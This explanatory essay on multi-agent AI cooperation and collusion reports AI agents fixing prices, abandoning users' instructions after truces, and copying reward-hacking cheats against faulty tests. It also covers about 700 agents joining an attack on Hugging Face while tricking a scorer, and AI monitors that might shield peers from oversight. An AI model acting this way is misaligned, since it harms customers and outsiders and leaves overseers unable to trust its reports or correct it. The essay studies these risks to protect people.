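| Outcome | Systems serve their users | AI as a whole serves society | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | No | No | The future contains almost nothing that people value |
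| **B** | Yes | No | A small minority takes absolute power and abuses it, or factions go to war |
| **C** | Yes | Yes | Everyone has a good future |

Outcome B is probably better than A, but Kosoy could imagine versions of B that would be worse. In her view, the right priority depends on which kind of alignment people would achieve anyway, which is harder, whether one requires the other, and how bad B would be for people outside the minority. She wasn't convinced that aligning AI with society should be the main focus.

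Christiano questioned how technical research would prevent B. He asked why a group with far more power than everyone else would use a method for sharing it, and why companies and governments couldn't use aligned AI to represent their shareholders and citizens. Kosoy answered that it is hard to build a democratic system out of AI systems that each serve a single user. Someone has to combine people's preferences into instructions, and a powerful system could magnify any mistake. If there are only a few systems, anyone who seizes control of the channel the public uses to instruct them would gain enormous power.

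Alignment work may also have to come first. Nisan, another reader of Critch's post, gave the example of an AI system that helps two people write a contract under a policy set by a third. Developers can't build it until they know how to make a system do what a person wants, and a rough method might not be reliable enough. Better alignment methods could also strengthen public demands that companies not release products that do things nobody wants. Nisan still thought both kinds of work needed special effort, because the free market might not provide either.

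Rohin Shah put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing to prevent it. His main reason for not putting it higher was that companies already have strong incentives to make AI do what they want. He thought he and Critch might agree about those incentives and disagree mainly about governance, since he was much more optimistic that society would handle the remaining problems by default.

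People who agree on the size of each risk could still disagree about where an extra researcher would help most. Suppose alignment failures pose a 10% risk and failures among aligned systems pose a 5% risk. If an extra researcher could remove one ten-thousandth of the first risk or one thousandth of the second, working on the second would reduce the total risk five times as much. This could happen if companies already employed thousands of people to work on alignment and almost nobody to work on agreements between companies.

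Critch's priorities therefore depend on companies solving most of the alignment problem for commercial reasons, and on technical research making agreements easier to reach. Christiano's priorities depend on existing institutions still working when AI does most of the work, and on people getting honest warnings early enough to act. If commercial incentives produce systems that only seem to serve their users, Christiano's case for alignment research becomes stronger. But those systems might also falsely reassure the people trying to negotiate a slowdown, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

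## Could better cooperation among AI systems make people less safe?

Better cooperation could make people less safe because the skills that let AI agents cooperate also let them collude at the expense of others, such as customers, overseers or the public. Researchers have seen agents keep prices high, copy one another's cheating and join an attack that no user had asked for. The risk depends largely on whether the people affected can see, influence and stop what the agents agree to do.

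Critch raised this worry even about the kind of MARL he considered most promising. He warned that machines might cooperate "at the exclusion of humans", who could gradually lose influence to machines that cooperate better and faster, and perhaps be replaced by them. In a comment exchange with Christiano on Critch's post, Vanessa Kosoy added that if the methods for aligning each system with its user are flawed, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating. Badly aligned systems that can't work together may at least interfere with each other.

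### How cooperation becomes collusion

Suppose two shops buy an item for $10 and can sell it for $14 or $13. Every day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. The table shows daily profits in dollars, with shop A's first.

| | B charges $14 | B charges $13 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $14** | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| **A charges $13** | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $14 means cooperating and charging $13 means defecting. If the shops compete only once, both charge $13. If they compete every day, each can respond to a price cut with one of its own, and this threat can keep both prices at $14.

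Moving from $13 to $14 is a Pareto improvement for the shops, because each earns $50 more per day. But the customers pay $100 more in total. Researchers who counted only the shops' payoffs would record a success. The traveller's dilemma in the CoopEval benchmark has the same problem.

The shops need the same skills as two fishing fleets trying not to overfish a lake. They have to predict each other's behaviour, reward restraint and punish cheating. These skills work equally well whether outsiders gain or lose from the result.

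### From simulated sellers to petrol stations

Economists have shown that simple learning algorithms can find such arrangements by themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that set prices repeatedly using Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time and gradually returned to high prices, much like a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. The result held when Calvano and colleagues changed the number of sellers, gave them different costs or demand, or added uncertainty.

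Evidence from a real market points the same way. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that chose the software might also have differed from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

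In a 2020 working paper from this project, Assad reported that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. If the software had only cut costs or predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

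It doesn't show how. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as the simulated sellers did. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss another possibility, that a software supplier acts as a hub through which its customers coordinate.

### Prices set by language models

Language models may collude sooner than simple learning algorithms, since they don't have to learn about price wars by trial and error. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight Claude agents had the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic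 removed all direct channels, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

Matching prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because identical sellers competing fiercely would also charge the same price. Anthropic interprets the matching as collusion but doesn't report how far prices rose. The explicit agreements in the first version are stronger evidence.

Copies of one model may coordinate especially easily because they tend to make the same choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. But similarity can ruin cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

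### When agents make peace without asking their users

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting jobs. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. Over 120 runs with each model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled.

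Mythos 5 seems to cooperate better, but its truces sometimes went against what users had asked for. In several runs, the agents agreed to a contest to see which version of the software performed best. The losers then handed control to the winner and abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in the language Rust had looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

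In many other successful truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. The sabotage stopped either way, but asking a human left the decision with the people who had given the instructions. A test that recorded only whether the agents stopped fighting would not show this difference.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also lead one another to misbehave without any agreement. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code specifically to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

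In the main experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. The table combines results from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |

The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every correct solution failed, which may be why rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only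 from 96% to 68%.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later, but reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. In a smaller team experiment without warnings, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning.

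These experiments show that testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem. They don't show how often it would arise in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task had a faulty test. The cheating also didn't always persist. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

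### Agents that gave up their own success

In July 2026, agents worked together on a much larger scale while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had been assigned impossible tasks and were trying to learn how to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

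Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of success to get information for the group. A coordinating agent had others recruit volunteers, usually agents with little of their computing budget left. The recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. They told one reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose and that its sacrifice would help hundreds of others. Another agent had a very large budget left and worried about losing its chance, but agreed after others urged it to.

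This looks like generosity, though the agents often expected to lose little. Many wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for something they had already done. OpenAI wasn't using the check they feared. Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifiers tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check these classifications in detail.

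The group cooperated unusually well by the standards of the games in earlier sections. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. The agents developed rules for deciding who was in charge of a job and for vetoing one another's plans, and some signed their messages so that others could check who had sent them. These rules and signatures resemble the institutions that researchers hope will help AI agents trust one another.

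Most of the agents the investigators sampled recognised that they were doing something unintended. One refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some time took part. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. A group of agents can therefore do serious harm without being hostile to people.

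Nobody has established why some agents sacrificed themselves. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The models may have learned to be too agreeable, picked up self-sacrifice from examples in human writing, or been trained alongside other agents and rewarded for the group's success. If the last explanation is right, some MARL research could directly add to this danger.

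*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests a way to distinguish between two motives for sacrificing reward. Agents that care about the group's success should sacrifice more when they expect the group to benefit more, while agents that are following their peers' instructions should sacrifice more when the pressure is stronger. The incident included apparent examples of both. Teaching agents to ignore orders from unauthorised peers would help with sacrifices made under pressure, but might do little about those made for the group's success.

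Loyalty among AI systems would be especially dangerous if people relied on some of them to monitor others. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), the computer scientist Dawn Song warns that oversight would fail if a monitor protected its peers instead of reporting their failures. Critics of a study she led replied that its setup may have encouraged AI systems to protect each other.

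Coordination among AI monitors could make a dangerous action much more likely to go unreported. Suppose each of five monitors has an independent 80% chance of reporting the action. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they coordinate so that either all of them report it or none do, and they still report 80% of the time, that chance rises to 1 in 5.

### Would companies build these skills anyway?

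Critch also worried that MARL would mainly help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving agents. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* argues more broadly that progress on helping one person direct one AI system could speed up deployment and bring about a world of many interacting people and systems before anyone had prepared for it.

A common reply is that companies will develop these skills whatever safety researchers do. Anthropic's experiments lend this some support. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many changes to the code but combined few of them into the finished product. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of their changes, mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined most of its changes while sharing a substantial amount of code. Teamwork had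 improved, although all the games were bad.

Companies also have a clear reason to keep improving cooperation among AI systems. In one test, 45 Mythos Preview agents working as a group found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. However, the group searched a wider area, and the two methods were about equally efficient on the same code. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone. Such a search can help defenders fix vulnerabilities or attackers exploit them.

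Anthropic argues that people will learn how to make interactions between agents go well "one way or another", and that it would be better to learn this before agents are widespread. The argument is persuasive for skills that companies can sell, though Anthropic is one of the companies selling them. But even if a skill is inevitable, developing it sooner leaves less time to prepare for it.

The reply is much weaker for skills that protect outsiders. In the earlier example, each shop earns $50 less per day if its pricing agent refuses to collude. Companies may therefore pay for better teamwork and neglect restraint, so researchers have a reason to choose carefully which skills they work on.

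### Which abilities should researchers favour?

In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano uses "differential progress" for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. For cooperation, this means favouring abilities that improve joint welfare more than they help with coercion or collusion. Joint welfare has to include outsiders, such as the two shops' customers. When the shops raise their prices, they gain $100 and their customers lose $100, so the total doesn't change. If the higher price also deters some customers who would have paid $13, the total falls.

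Commitment devices can make people less safe unless somebody limits what they can enforce. They can make threats believable as well as promises, and they can make collusion more stable. For example, if a shop earns $300 instead of $200 on the day it breaks a price-fixing agreement, the temptation to break it protects customers, and a binding agreement would remove that protection.

A contract is harder to use as a threat if both parties must consent to it, but this requirement doesn't help customers if both shops want to collude. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, and whoever runs a contract system for AI agents could do the same. Needing an outside enforcer is an advantage in this respect, because agents that can bind themselves just by reading each other's code have no enforcer who could refuse.

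The ability to model other agents has more mixed effects. Anthropic tested whether an agent could make good decisions using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Detecting lies protects an agent's user. Anthropic also suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated their conflicts partly because they didn't consider what the other agents wanted.

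However, the Rust agent used its understanding of the others to look for contest rules they would accept that favoured Rust. Opponent shaping can likewise teach an agent to extort a co-player. Researchers could therefore prioritise detecting deception and recognising honest misunderstandings over predicting how much pressure will make someone give in. These abilities can't be completely separated, because an agent that understands why others distrust it may also become better at deceiving them.

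Norms of fairness towards outsiders look like the best of the three, because they target the difference between cooperation and collusion. They would let two shops share a delivery van but not fix prices. A rule against harming any outsider would be too broad, since even an honest price cut harms a competitor. Developers would have to decide which harms count, and people may disagree about that.

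A few agents with such norms can sometimes protect everyone. If one shop always charges $13 and can serve all the customers, its rival has to match that price or lose them. But a refusal has less effect when the other agents don't need the one that refuses. The agent that declined to attack Hugging Face didn't stop the others, and honest agents in Vaid's networks slowed the cheating mainly when they posted warnings.

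### Including the people affected

Tests of cooperation could start by measuring effects on people outside the group. A pricing test could report customers' losses alongside sellers' profits, and a test that gives agents conflicting jobs could check whether they consulted their users. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work, because an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team.

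People also need ways to intervene while agents are working. Agents could pause when their users' instructions conflict and ask the users to decide. When an agent discovers a faulty test or a forbidden shortcut, it could warn the other agents and a person who can correct the system. Vaid's results suggest that this warning should come before the system accepts the first violation.

Making agreements public would help but wouldn't always be enough. The listings board that let Claude agents match prices without talking could also help customers find the cheapest seller. A regulator might need to see the sellers' private messages and test how their agents respond to a price cut.

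Many interactions will happen too quickly for people to approve each one. Customers, workers or residents could help set the rules in advance, using some of the voting and deliberation methods described earlier, and have a right to challenge the results. They could also use their own AI agents to watch for violations. But if those agents are copies of the ones they monitor, they may miss the same problems or side with them, so people would still need an independent way to check the monitoring agents.
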